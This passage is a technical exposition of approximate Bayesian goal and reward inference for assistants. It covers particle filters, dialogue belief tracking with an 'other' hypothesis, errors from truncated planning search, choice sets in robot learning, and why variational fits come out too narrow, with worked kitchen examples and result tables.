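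Their proposal works like autocomplete. It usually takes the tower the player touched last and completes it using a model of which letters tend to follow which. If that tower doesn't look like part of a word, it allows for the possibility that the player moved a block to reach one underneath.

After each move, the algorithm draws N new words from the proposal. It sets each word's importance weight according to how well a player spelling that word would explain all the moves so far. It multiplies the weights of its older particles by the likelihood of the latest move, then resamples the whole collection back down to N particles. Resampling can still delete the right word, but the algorithm may draw it from the proposal again later.

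The planning calculation matters because autocomplete doesn't account for what the player could have done instead. Suppose the player puts I on top of N and K, which suggests "pink", and then puts T on the P. The letters still suggest "pink", but a player who wanted that word would not have covered the P.

The study used 16 scenarios, each with 9 to 11 blocks that could spell between 145 and 807 English words. The researchers recruited 100 participants, and 50 of them saw each scenario. The animation paused at several points so that participants could add or remove guesses. If a participant had n guesses, the researchers gave each a probability of 1/n and paid 10/n cents when one was right. They excluded 175 of the 800 responses because those participants had never updated their guesses or only added to them.

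The scenarios fell into four groups. In the first, the player built the word up, so autocomplete was enough. In the second, some moves made an obvious completion irrational, as with "pink". In the third, the garden paths, the early moves suggested a wrong word but only prepared for the right one. The last group had uncommon or longer target words such as "chump" and "wizard".

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared the participants with exact inference over every possible word, with the particle method, and with the proposal's guesses alone. This is the average probability that each gave to the right word:

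| Scenarios | People | Exact | 2 particles | 10 particles | 50 particles | Guesses alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.139 | 0.153 | 0.153 | 0.183 | 0.176 | 0.132–0.141 |
| Autocomplete is enough | 0.137 | 0.157 | 0.183 | 0.193 | 0.176 | 0.131–0.146 |
| Irrational alternatives | 0.179 | 0.194 | 0.169 | 0.234 | 0.213 | 0.134–0.159 |
| Garden paths | 0.112 | 0.109 | 0.139 | 0.140 | 0.148 | 0.138–0.152 |
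| Uncommon words | 0.119 | 0.149 | 0.123 | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.101–0.117 |

### What more particles bought

Increasing the number of particles from 2 to 50 raised the average only from 0.153 to 0.176, and 10 particles did slightly better than 50. Even this small rise may be largely due to chance, because another set of results in the paper, with the same planning budget and search method, gives 0.177 for 2 particles and 0.178 for 50.

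The extra particles did make the runs agree more closely. In that second set, the standard deviation between runs fell from 0.218 with two particles to 0.095 with ten and 0.049 with 50. An average over runs cannot show this benefit. A filter that was certain of the right word in 18 runs out of 100, and certain of a wrong word in the other 82, would have the same average as one that gave the right word a probability of 0.18 every time. An assistant runs its filter once for each user, so the spread between runs matters as much as the average.

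The approximation beat exact inference, which is exact only under its own model. That model used word frequencies as the prior and spread probability over hundreds of words. The particle method's proposal favors words that complete visible towers, which were often good guesses in these scenarios. A small sample does not fully correct for this preference, and that probably helped here. The particle method could therefore be overconfident relative to the exact posterior and still give the right word more probability.

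A better proposal can reduce the number of particles the filter needs. With two particles, the filter's accuracy averaged 0.115 when the proposal completed a randomly chosen tower and 0.153 with the more careful proposal. With 50 particles, the averages were closer, at 0.160 and 0.176. The random-tower guesses alone never got above 0.072, so checking them against the player's moves more than doubled their accuracy once the filter had at least five particles.

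The "chump" scenario shows what happens when a proposal rarely suggests the right goal. The moves made "jump" and "hump" look likely, and most participants did not think of "chump" until the last step. The two-particle filter mostly missed it too. Exact inference gave "chump" a significant probability at an earlier pause, despite its low prior. A few informative moves can overcome a low prior, but only if the word is among the candidates when those moves occur.

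### Garden paths

In one garden-path scenario the player was spelling "mother", but the early moves suggested "atom" and "custom". After eight moves, participants and the two-particle filter still gave those words a high probability. The proposal alone no longer did, because it keeps no record of earlier guesses. Filters with more particles tend to recover from the misleading start because they add more new words at each step.

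Exact inference also had "atom" and "custom" among its five most probable words at this stage, and it had the lowest accuracy of any method across the garden-path scenarios. The early moves were real evidence for the wrong words. The approximation error is the extra confidence that comes from having room for only two hypotheses, both of which may be words that fitted the opening moves.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues present such errors as evidence about human thinking. To measure how similar two sets of beliefs were, they took the smaller and larger of the two probabilities for each word, then divided the sum of the smaller ones by the sum of the larger ones. The score runs from 0, for beliefs with no words in common, to 1, for identical beliefs. Against the participants, the two-particle filter scored 0.354, exact inference 0.309, and guesses alone between 0.303 and 0.318. The two-particle filter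 also came closest to matching how much people's answers varied. Two halves of the participants scored 0.44 against each other, so the filter leaves part of human behaviour unexplained. People held on to garden-path guesses even more than the filter did.

This is good support for the filter as a model of how people guess, but a poor reason to build an assistant that way. The participants were onlookers with at most ten cents at stake each time the animation paused, and a few quick guesses suited the task. An assistant may act on its guess, and the user has to live with the result. A designer who chose the number of particles that best matched people would pick two, the least consistent setting tested. For practical use, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest 20 particles, which reduced the standard deviation to 0.069 and took 0.44 seconds per move on a laptop, compared with 7.3 seconds for exact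 inference.

### Keeping unmentioned goals in the belief

Designers of spoken dialogue systems faced the same problem earlier. A tourist information system must work out which venue a caller wants from speech it often recognizes incorrectly, and it cannot keep a separate probability for every combination of venue type, food, area and price. In *The Hidden Information State Approach to Dialog Management*, Young, Schatzmann and colleagues started with a single partition, their term for a group of goals, which contained every possible goal and had a probability of 1.

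The system splits partitions as the conversation requires. If the caller seems to mention a bar, the system creates a partition for bars and gives it its prior probability, 0.4 in the paper's example. The remaining 0.6 stays with the other venues. If the caller later mentions a restaurant, the system splits the 0.6 again. An unmentioned goal still has some probability because it belongs to the remainder.

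The same idea protects against mishearing. The speech recogniser supplies a short list of things the caller might have said, and the system adds a "null" action for anything not on the list. In a sample dialogue, the caller asks for a restaurant, but the system asks about a hotel twice. By then its belief in "restaurant" is about as strong as its belief in "hotel", so it offers the caller a choice between the two and eventually recommends a Russian restaurant.

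In *Effective Handling of Dialogue State in the Hidden Information State POMDP-based Dialogue Manager*, Gašić and Young found that the number of partitions grew exponentially with the length of the conversation. In simulations with many recognition errors, one update took 0.03 seconds early on and more than a second in the longest dialogues.

An earlier version of the system pruned partitions with very low probability. *Training and Evaluation of the HIS POMDP Dialogue System in Noise* (Gašić, Keizer and colleagues, 2008) reports that, in a trial with 36 people at three noise levels, this version did significantly better than a conventional system that tracked a single interpretation. But Gašić and Young point out that deleting a partition makes it impossible to recreate the goals inside it.

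One solution is to store each value together with its complement. When the caller may have said "Italian", the system creates one set of partitions for Italian food and a matching set for food that is not Italian. To save space later, it finds the least probable value and merges each partition that has that value into the matching partition that does not, adding their probabilities. If that value is Italian, the merged partitions still include Italian restaurants, and the system can split them again if the caller mentions Italian food. Ordinary pruning followed by normalisation would instead give that probability to the rival goals.

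An older pruning method merged individual partitions with low probability. Young, Gašić and colleagues (2013) note in *POMDP-based Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems* that this can remove a probable value if its probability is spread over many partitions. For example, "Italian" might be likely overall while every specific combination of Italian food, area and price is unlikely. A newer method avoids this by adding up the probability of each value before pruning. With both methods limited to 300 partitions, the newer one did significantly better in noisy conditions.

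Gašić and Young also tested limits of 3, 30 and 300 partitions in simulated dialogues. Three partitions could represent only about two of the caller's requirements, while a typical caller had four, so the system did badly even when its input contained no errors. Thirty partitions worked far better, but raising the limit to 300 made little further difference when the caller's goal stayed fixed. When callers changed their minds in noisy conditions, 30 partitions worked better than 300. The system had no model of changing goals, and pruning partly made up for this by helping it discard outdated evidence.

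### The "other" hypothesis

A simpler version of the remainder is an extra hypothesis, "other", which stands for every goal not on the list. Bohus and Rudnicky (2006) used one for dialogue systems in *A K Hypotheses + Other Belief Updating Model*. For each item of information, such as the start time of a room booking, their system tracks up to k possible values and puts the rest of the probability on "other".

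Most systems of the time updated their beliefs with simple rules. If the caller seemed to say yes to "Did you say 10 a.m.?", the system set its confidence in that time to 1, and if the caller seemed to say no, it deleted the value. Bohus (2007), in *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces*, objects that such rules lead to "polarized beliefs" that are badly calibrated. The system can also mishear the reply. In one example from the thesis, the caller answers "yes until noon" and the system hears "guest until one".

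Bohus and Rudnicky instead trained a statistical model on labelled conversations to make the updates. In a user study, the model significantly improved task success and efficiency across a wide range of recognition error rates. They later found a small flaw in how they had selected the model's inputs, but further experiments suggested that it made little difference. Such training lets a designer learn from data how much probability to leave on "other". However, it requires conversations in which someone has recorded what the user wanted, and what the model learns may not apply to users with different habits.

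Without such data, "other" needs a prior and a likelihood, like any other goal. The prior could be the share of past users whose goals were not on the list. The likelihood is harder to specify because it requires predicting how people behave when they want something the designer has not thought of.

Suppose the kitchen assistant lists only tea and coffee, and gives "other" a prior of 0.20, the correct total for soup and the hot-water bottle. After the kettle, the cupboard and the coffee jar, its belief depends heavily on the likelihood it uses for "other":

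| Likelihood of each action under "other" | Tea | Coffee | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, as if choosing at random among 20 actions | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 0.2, as if choosing at random among 5 actions | 0.67 | 0.04 | 0.30 |
| How often users in general take that action | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |
| 0.5, as if choosing at random between 2 actions | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Exact posterior | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.76 |

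Modelling "other" as a random choice among 20 actions biases the assistant towards tea, leaving it as sure of tea as if "other" did not exist. People with unlisted goals also fill kettles, but this assumption makes filling the kettle 16 times as likely under tea as under "other", and walking past the coffee jar ten times as likely. The cupboard favours "other" by a factor of only 2.5. The longer a task goes on, the more such routine actions add up in favour of the wrong goal.

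Basing the likelihoods under "other" on how users in general behave fixes part of this, because it makes the kettle a likely action there too. It still understates the significance of the cupboard, because most users never open it. Giving every action a higher likelihood overstates the evidence for "other" instead. At 0.5, the probability of "other" exceeds the exact figure here, and it would also rise when a tea drinker did something slightly unusual, so the assistant would ask unnecessary questions.

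A designer can also drop the requirement that the likelihoods under "other" add up to one over the possible actions, and assign the same fixed score to anything the user does. The score then sets how badly the listed goals must fit the user's actions before the assistant doubts them all. This may be useful as an alarm, but the resulting figure for "other" is no longer a probability, so the assistant can't compare it with the 0.94 for tea.

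Even with a well-chosen "other", the assistant does not know what to fetch. It can only ask an open question or look for more candidates. Some recent systems generate new candidates without keeping any probability in reserve. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a cooking robot that uses a language model to add and remove goals as the person works. The robot asks a question when its uncertainty over the listed goals, measured as entropy scaled for the length of the list, exceeds a threshold based on how disruptive an interruption would be. On that scale, which runs from 0 for certainty to 1 for an even spread, the kitchen posterior scores 0.49 with all four goals listed and 0.42 with the hot-water bottle missing. If the threshold were 0.45, the robot would ask only when the right goal was already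 on its list.

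## When the search for the user's plan is cut short

An assistant can have the right goal on its list, with a sensible prior, and still reject it because the assistant plans poorly. To compute the Boltzmann likelihood of an action, the assistant must estimate the cost of the best plan that starts with that action. The planning budget limits the search for that plan, for instance by capping how many states of the world the assistant examines. When the budget runs out, the assistant uses a rough estimate of the cost of the rest of the plan.

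Suppose the kitchen assistant stops searching before it discovers that the hot-water bottle is in the bedroom cupboard. Opening the cupboard then seems as pointless for someone who wants the bottle as for someone who wants tea, so the assistant gives that action a likelihood of 0.02 under both goals. The correct likelihood for the bottle is 0.6. With everything else unchanged, the assistant assigns a probability of 0.80 to tea and 0.09 to the bottle, while the exact posterior is 0.22 for tea and 0.74 for the bottle. The assistant considered all four goals and summed over them exactly, so the whole error came from one bad estimate of the effort needed to get the bottle.

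### How cost errors add up

Write the estimated cost as the true cost plus an error, Q̂_g(a) = Q_g(a) + e_g(a). The assistant puts this estimate into the Boltzmann likelihood in place of the true cost. Dividing the result by the correct likelihood and taking logarithms gives the error from one action:

d_g(a) = −β e_g(a) − log Σ P(a′ | g) exp(−β e_g(a′))

The first term comes from the action the user took. The second comes from the normalising sum, which includes the estimated cost of every action open to the user. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so their logarithms add, and after T actions the error in the log posterior odds of goal g against goal h is

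Σ [d_g(a_t) − d_h(a_t)]

If the search overestimates every action's cost by the same amount c, the first term is −βc and the second is +βc, so they cancel. An assistant that forgets how long the kettle takes to boil makes this harmless kind of mistake, because the user has to wait whichever action comes first. Missing the bottle in the cupboard affects only the plan that goes through the cupboard, so that error doesn't cancel. With β at 1, overestimating that plan's cost by 4.3 cuts the likelihood from 0.6 to 0.02, which shifts the log odds by 3.4.

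Smaller errors can do as much damage if they persist. Suppose the evidence favours neither of two goals, but a cost error adds 0.5 to the log odds of one of them at every step. After ten steps the log odds are 5, which is about 148 to 1, or a probability of 0.993. The error can also cancel real evidence. If each action adds 0.5 in favour of the right goal and the cost error subtracts 0.5, the assistant still gives that goal a probability of 0.5 after ten steps, when it should give it 0.993.

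Independent errors that average zero add up more slowly. If their standard deviation is 0.5 per step, their total has a standard deviation of 1.6 after ten steps, which corresponds to odds of about 5 to 1. But errors from a shortened search are unlikely to be independent, because a search that misses an obstacle at one step tends to miss it again at the next.

*Geometrically-Aware Goal Inference*, by Pompetzki, Le and colleagues, demonstrates the problem on a single task, in which an agent moves among obstacles and has three possible destinations. A predictor that assumed straight-line paths treated necessary detours as wasted effort, so it updated its probabilities wrongly. Another predictor, which planned a batch of paths around the obstacles, settled on the right destination.

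A baseline that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared with Sequential Inverse Plan Search shows the same build-up from another cause. It discounted distant rewards, so moving right was slightly more probable for someone who wanted the nearest gem, the red one, than for someone who wanted a gem further along. Over the first nine steps, this difference alone made the red gem the most probable goal.

### Too little evidence and too much

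The baseline used value iteration, which estimates how good every state is for a goal by repeatedly updating each state's estimate from those of its neighbours. If the only reward is at the goal, information about that reward spreads outwards one update at a time. In states the information has not yet reached, all actions look equally good under every goal, so the user's choice of action counts as no evidence about their goal.

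Zhi-Xuan and colleagues ran two versions of the baseline. One updated randomly drawn states, up to 250,000 times. The other was given the test routes in advance and updated only the states on them, which no working assistant could do. The table shows the average probability of the true goal at three points along the user's route, and how often that goal ranked first at the last point.

| Task and method | One quarter | Half | Three quarters | Ranked first | Seconds per step |
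|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Taxi, 3 goals** | | | | | |
| Inverse Plan Search | 0.44 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.67 | 2.6 |
| Value iteration, random states | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.2 |
| Value iteration, known routes | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.1 |
| **Doors, Keys & Gems, 3 goals** | | | | | |
| Inverse Plan Search | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.9 |
| Value iteration, random states | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 154 |
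| Value iteration, known routes | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.80 | 7.0 |
| **Block Words, 5 goals** | | | | | |
| Inverse Plan Search | 0.47 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 4.2 |
| Value iteration, random states | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 64 |
| Value iteration, known routes | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.96 | 2.1 |
| **Intrusion Detection, 20 goals** | | | | | |
| Inverse Plan Search | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 28 |
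| Value iteration, random states | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1,069 |
| Value iteration, known routes | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 6.0 |

In Doors, Keys & Gems, a maze with locked doors, value iteration on random states took nearly an hour of preparation and then gave each of the three goals a probability of one third throughout. An assistant with this belief would at least have reason to ask the user what they wanted. Value iteration on known routes was also underconfident. In Block Words, it ranked the right word first 96 per cent of the time but gave it an average probability of only 0.45. Some of this underconfidence comes from the rationality parameter, which was set to 1 in these tests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues raised it to 5 for their comparison with human observers, to bring the baseline's range closer to people's.

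Inverse Plan Search had the opposite problem in Intrusion Detection, where the observer must infer which attack a hacker is carrying out. On the less efficient routes, its average probability for the true goal was 0.80 at the halfway point, with a standard deviation of 0.41. A probability with that average can vary so much only if nearly every value is close to 0 or 1. The algorithm was therefore almost certain of the true goal in about four fifths of the tasks and gave it almost no probability in the rest. The figures were the same three quarters of the way through, so further observation did not help.

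A slower method that found an optimal plan for every goal at every step ranked the right goal first in all of these tasks, so the evidence was not misleading. The user model did not cause the errors either, since the routes came from the planning model that the algorithm assumed. The most likely cause is therefore approximation error. The slower method took 330 seconds a step, compared with 27 for Inverse Plan Search.

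### Planners that settle for a poor plan

Many assistants could borrow a general-purpose planner instead of building their own search. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, showed how to do this with two runs of the planner for each goal. One run finds the cost c(G, O) of a plan for goal G that includes the observed actions O, and the other finds the cost c(G, not O) of a plan that does not. The likelihood is then

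P(O | G) = 1 / (1 + exp(β [c(G, O) − c(G, not O)]))

The formula assumes the planner finds the lowest-cost plans, but this is often too slow. The earlier *Plan Recognition as Planning* points out that planners that accept a reasonably good plan can handle much larger problems. An error in a plan's cost enters the formula once, not at every step, but it can still be large. If both plans cost the same, the likelihood is 0.5, but with β at 1, two unnecessary actions in the plan that includes the observations reduce it to 0.12.

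Ramírez and Geffner compared an optimal planner, a faster planner that reported the best plan it found in the time allowed, and a greedy version of the faster planner that stopped at the first plan it found. These are their results for a version of Block Words with 20 possible words. The first figure in each cell is the share of problems in which the true word was among the most probable, and the second is the average number of words tied for most probable.

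| Share of actions seen | Optimal planner | Best plan in the time allowed | First plan found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.00 / 6 | 0.75 / 4.75 | 0 / 1.67 |
| 30% | 1.00 / 3.25 | 1.00 / 3 | 0.50 / 2 |
| 50% | 1.00 / 2.23 | 1.00 / 2.23 | 0.54 / 1.23 |
| 70% | 1.00 / 1.27 | 1.00 / 1.27 | 0.73 / 1.2 |
| 100% | 1.00 / 1.13 | 1.00 / 1.13 | 0.73 / 1.07 |

With a tenth of the actions visible, six words were tied under the correct costs. The greedy planner narrowed the field to one or two words and never included the right one. A plan with a wasted move makes one of the tied words look worse than the others, so errors in the costs can be mistaken for evidence. Ramírez and Geffner report how the goals ranked, not how probable the top ones were, so we can't tell from the table how confident the greedy version would have been.

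The greedy planner took about 53 seconds per problem, while the optimal one took 20 to 35 minutes. In some other tests, such as a grid world and a kitchen with three possible meals, the greedy planner did almost as well as the optimal one. Ramírez and Geffner conclude that it does not lag far behind, which is fair as an average over six domains. But a designer who tested it only in the kitchen would have missed the problem. The middle option took about four minutes and matched the optimal planner in Block Words once 30 per cent of the actions were visible.

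Even with optimal plans, the formula only approximates a goal's likelihood. It should add up the probabilities of all the plans that fit the observations, but it uses only the most efficient plan that fits them and the most efficient one that doesn't. Ramírez and Geffner give the case of four equally efficient plans, one of which includes the observed actions. The correct likelihood is 0.25, but the formula gives 0.5. The approximation works best when one plan is much more efficient than the rest. In a kitchen, where people can do many things in any order, the formula will favour goals that the user could have pursued in lots of other ways.

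Newer methods involve the same sum. Zhang, Ip and colleagues (2026), in *A Probabilistic Framework for Hierarchical Goal Recognition*, model a user who breaks a task such as making soup into smaller tasks, does them in some workable order, and may be only partway through. The likelihood sums over every such breakdown and order. Because the full sum is impractical, they replace it with an approximation that an existing planner can compute.

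Standard tests may hide these errors. In *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation*, Abdelwahed, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2026) argue that the existing datasets all come from one family of planners, so a recogniser may score well by sharing those planners' biases. They generated five different plans for each goal and tested a leading recogniser that uses quick estimates instead of full plans. With half the actions visible, its precision was 90 per cent if it had to succeed on only one of the five plans, and 54 per cent if it had to succeed on all of them. A stricter standard always lowers the score, but when every action was visible, precision fell only from 95 to 93 per cent. With a tenth of the actions visible, the recogniser still named just 1.5 goals on average.

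### The user's search and the assistant's

People also stop planning early. A user might fill the kettle before remembering that the hot-water bottle is upstairs. An assistant can include this limit in its user model, and the exact posterior then accounts for it. Sequential Inverse Plan Search, for example, models users as examining a random number of states before they act, 38 on average in the main tests. But an assistant introduces approximation error if it cuts its own search short to save time while assuming that the user plans well.

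Extra computing power affects the two cases differently. A longer search brings the assistant's belief closer to the exact posterior if its own search was too short, but it makes its model worse if the short search accurately described the user.

In practice, a single search cap can serve both purposes. In the open-ended Block Words study, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues estimated costs with a search capped at 100 steps. Their exact inference used the same capped search, so it is exact only if players plan that way. They tried caps from 5 to 500. Higher caps brought the model closer to the participants' guesses, but that does not establish which cap gives the best estimate of what the player wanted.

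*Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (2023) treats the user's planning limit as something to infer along with the goal. In one of its examples, an agent in a maze goes for a nearby star when the other star is harder to find. No set of preferences would lead a perfect planner to take all the routes in the example, but a planner that looks only a few moves ahead would take them. An assistant that accounts for this limit could offer a hint at the start instead of concluding that the user prefers the nearer star.

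Even with unlimited search, an assistant can be confidently wrong if its user model is wrong. The slow method that did so well in Intrusion Detection assumes that a plan becomes exponentially less probable the more it exceeds the optimal cost. In one maze, the agent walked past a key it needed for the blue gem and had to go back. Every plan for the blue gem that fitted this route was much longer than the best one, so the method became overconfident that the agent wanted the yellow gem. It was slow to change its estimate even after the agent turned back. All the plans the method computed were optimal, so the error came from a misspecified user model.

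Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested Sequential Inverse Plan Search on users who did not plan the way it assumes. The table shows how often the method ranked the right goal first after three quarters of the route. Random guessing would score 0.33 in the first task and 0.20 in the second.

| How the user planned | Doors, Keys & Gems | Block Words |
|---|---|---|
| As the algorithm assumed | 0.73 | 0.87 |
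| Gave up searching much sooner | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Searched more randomly | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| Noisy choice at each action | 0.58 | 0.82 |
| Optimally | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| With a different distance estimate | 0.90 | 0.43 |
| Five human volunteers | 0.79 | 0.73 |

Most of the fall to 0.43 in Block Words came from the simulated users' near-random behaviour rather than from assuming the wrong planner. These users estimated their distance from the goal by counting its unfinished parts, and this estimate was so crude that they acted almost at random. An algorithm that assumed the same estimate scored only 0.37 on them. Users who act sensibly allow a fairer comparison. The algorithm identified their goals 77 per cent of the time when it assumed the right distance estimate and 33 per cent when it assumed the crude one.

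The results with human volunteers are encouraging, but they come from a pilot study of five people. Small differences in the table may be due to chance, since the same matched setting in Block Words scored 0.87 in one set of runs and 0.77 in another. The table also leaves out the probabilities, so we can't tell whether the algorithm gave a high probability to the wrong goals it picked.

### The actions the user passed up

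An assistant can also save time by leaving some of the user's alternatives out of the normalising sum. Leaving out an action a′ divides the likelihood of each remaining action by 1 − P(a′ | g). This raises the likelihood most for goals under which the user would probably have chosen a′.

Suppose someone who wants coffee picks up the jar with probability 0.9, and nobody else touches it. If the assistant doesn't consider that action, the probability it assigns to walking past the jar, given that the person wants coffee, rises from 0.05 to 0.5, the same as for the other goals. The walk past the jar is then no longer evidence against coffee, so the probability that the goal is the hot-water bottle stays at 0.67 instead of rising to 0.74.

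Leaving out an alternative action can also make the assistant too sure. Suppose a user who wants tea starts by taking out the teapot with probability 0.2 and otherwise starts by filling the kettle, and nobody else starts with the teapot. If the assistant leaves the teapot out of the sum, it gives filling the kettle a likelihood of 1 under tea instead of 0.8. After seeing the user fill the kettle, it then puts the probability of tea at 0.62 instead of 0.56.

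Including too many alternatives is a more familiar problem in robotics. In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe a person using a joystick to show a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee upright. The person lacks the skill to avoid spilling at least three quarters of it. Most robots would compare this attempt with every movement the arm could make, including perfect ones, and conclude that the person wants the coffee spilled. The robot should compare the attempt only with the person's choice set, the movements this person can produce.

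The robot can only guess at the choice set, so Jonnavittula and Losey asked whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate it. They measured confidence by the entropy of the robot's belief and compared each robot with an ideal learner that knows the true choice set. They proved that a robot that overestimates the set has entropy equal to or lower than the ideal learner's, so it tends towards overconfidence. At worst, it becomes certain of the wrong preference. They also proved that a robot that underestimates the set has equal or higher entropy. At worst, it learns nothing.

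The proof assumes a person who always picks the best available movement, and the teapot example shows that the rule can fail for a less consistent user. But Jonnavittula and Losey also simulated users at several levels of consistency in four environments, including a lunar lander and a team of three race cars. Robots that overestimated the choice set were again overconfident compared with the ideal learner, and those that underestimated it were overcautious.

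Waiting for the user to reveal the full choice set takes too long, because people who are trying to teach seldom demonstrate the worst options. If a fairly consistent user (β of 5) can either tilt the cup or turn it over, the chance that they turn it over at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent. Jonnavittula and Losey instead generate alternatives from the demonstrations themselves, by adding small errors, removing some of the joystick inputs or holding the inputs steadier. Compared with these clumsier versions, the user's spill looks like an attempt to keep the cup upright.

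They tested the method with ten students, who each gave three to five demonstrations of three tasks. It estimated the students' objectives more accurately than either a robot that assumed they could do anything or one that considered only small random errors. The students preferred it by a significant margin. The experimenters set up every task so that users could not show what they wanted, which is the situation the method is for. With capable users, the method's caution would discard useful evidence. The study measured the accuracy of the estimates, so the evidence about confidence comes from the proofs and simulations.

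### Shortcuts that are right on average

A shortened calculation can be unbiased. In *Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past*, Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2023) infer a goal from a single snapshot of where someone is. The likelihood of that snapshot given a goal is a sum over every path that passes through the observed position on the way to the goal. An earlier method simulated whole journeys and threw away those that missed the position, which took more than 300,000 samples per goal on a grid of 49 squares. Chandra and colleagues start from the position and trace paths forwards to the goal and backwards into the past, so every sampled path passes through it. They report comparable results with ten samples per goal.

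The algorithm's rule for ending a backward path comes from computer graphics, where it is called Russian roulette. At each step the algorithm stops with a fixed probability, say one in ten. If it continues, it multiplies the path's weight by 10/9 to make up for the paths that stopped. The estimate is then correct on average, however long the paths are. A fixed limit on length would always discard the long paths, so it would underestimate the probability of any goal that people usually reach by a long route.

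Chandra and colleagues measured how much probability each ten-sample estimate had in the wrong place. On the grid, with the person starting anywhere, the average error was 0.05 for their method and 0.16 for the earlier one. In a maze with keys, the errors were 0.11 for their method and 0.41 for the earlier one, and in a puzzle with lettered blocks they were 0.36 and 0.99. These comparisons treat their own method with 1,000 samples as the truth. When they instead treated the earlier method with 10,000 samples as the truth, the gap in the maze narrowed, with errors of 0.41 for their method and 0.67 for the earlier one. An average error of 0.36 in the blocks puzzle is large for an assistant that will act on one estimate.

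As with importance weights, a single run can still be far off. Suppose the likelihood estimate at each step is unbiased but has a standard deviation of half the true value. After ten independent steps, the standard deviation of the product is 2.9 times its true value. Averaging the likelihoods from more runs reduces this error, whereas a steady bias of 0.5 per step would remain.

When movement is continuous, the normalising constant is harder to compute because it covers infinitely many paths. The likelihood divides by this constant, so even an unbiased estimate of the constant gives a biased likelihood. If the true value is 1 and the estimate is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the average of one over the estimate is 1.33 instead of 1. In *Bayesian Inverse Motion Planning for Online Goal Inference in Continuous Domains*, Zhi-Xuan, Kondic and colleagues avoid this bias by changing the user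 model. They assume that the person plans with the same sampling algorithm as the observer, which lets them estimate the probability of a path without bias. The approximation is then part of the user model, and whether it is harmless depends on how well that model describes real people.

They compared their method with a Laplace approximation, which represents all the paths to a goal by a bell curve around the optimal one and so leaves out routes that pass an obstacle on the other side. They tested both on 45 simulated journeys, each with three possible destinations. The Brier score in the table adds up the squared differences between the stated probabilities and the truth, so lower is better.

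| Share of journey seen | True goal, Laplace | True goal, sampling | Brier, Laplace | Brier, sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| One quarter | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| One third | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| One half | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

After a quarter of the journey, both methods gave the true destination an average probability of 0.61, but the Laplace approximation had a much worse Brier score because it was often sure of the wrong destination. It did little better than giving each destination a probability of one third, which would have scored 0.67. By the halfway mark, the Laplace approximation had the better score. An assistant that can wait might therefore do well with this method, which takes less computation, but one that has to step in early would often help with the wrong task if it used it.

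## Fitted and sampled beliefs about reward functions

An assistant can also infer a reward function instead of using a list of goals. A reward function assigns each situation a number for how much the user likes it. In the kitchen, the assistant would estimate how much the user values each of tea, coffee, soup and a hot-water bottle. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning starts with a prior over reward functions and uses Bayes' rule to update it from demonstrations, which are records of what the user did in each state. The likelihood is again the Boltzmann rule, but with values in place of costs. Q(s, a) now means the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards, so higher is better.

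Rewards can take any value, so the sum in Bayes' rule becomes an integral, which can be solved exactly only in special cases. The assistant can fit a simple distribution to the posterior or draw samples from it.

Demonstrations rarely identify a single reward function. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which a user keeps returning to one state but sometimes moves by chance to one of two others. The user might value any of the three states. The paper says the posterior over reward functions in such problems typically has several peaks.

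### Why a fitted belief is too narrow

Variational inference chooses a family of simple distributions, often bell curves, and looks for the member q that is closest to the exact posterior p. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also governs how many particles a filter needs. Here it compares q with p:

KL(q‖p) = ∫ q(R) log [q(R) / p(R)] dR

The assistant cannot compute this, because it does not know p. Chan and van der Schaar (2021), in *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from the standard substitute, which is to maximise

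E_q[log P(D | R)] − KL(q‖prior)

where D is the set of demonstrations. The best q is the same for both. The first term favours rewards that explain the demonstrations, and the second keeps q close to the prior.

The divergence is an average over q, so it heavily penalises a fit for putting probability where p has almost none. The penalty for leaving out regions where p has plenty is small, so minimising the divergence favours narrow fits.

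Suppose the exact posterior over two rewards is Gaussian, with variances of 1 and a correlation of ρ. A factorised fit treats the rewards as independent, with variances v₁ and v₂. Apart from a constant, its divergence is

½ [(v₁ + v₂) / (1 − ρ²) − log v₁ − log v₂]

Setting the derivative with respect to v₁ to zero gives v₁ = 1 − ρ², and the same holds for v₂. With a correlation of 0.9, each fitted variance is 0.19, whereas the true variance is 1. The fitted value is the variance each reward would have if the assistant already knew the other one. As a result, the fit's 90 per cent interval for a reward contains the true value only about 53 per cent of the time. Minimising KL(p‖q) instead would give the correct variance, but that requires averaging over the exact posterior.

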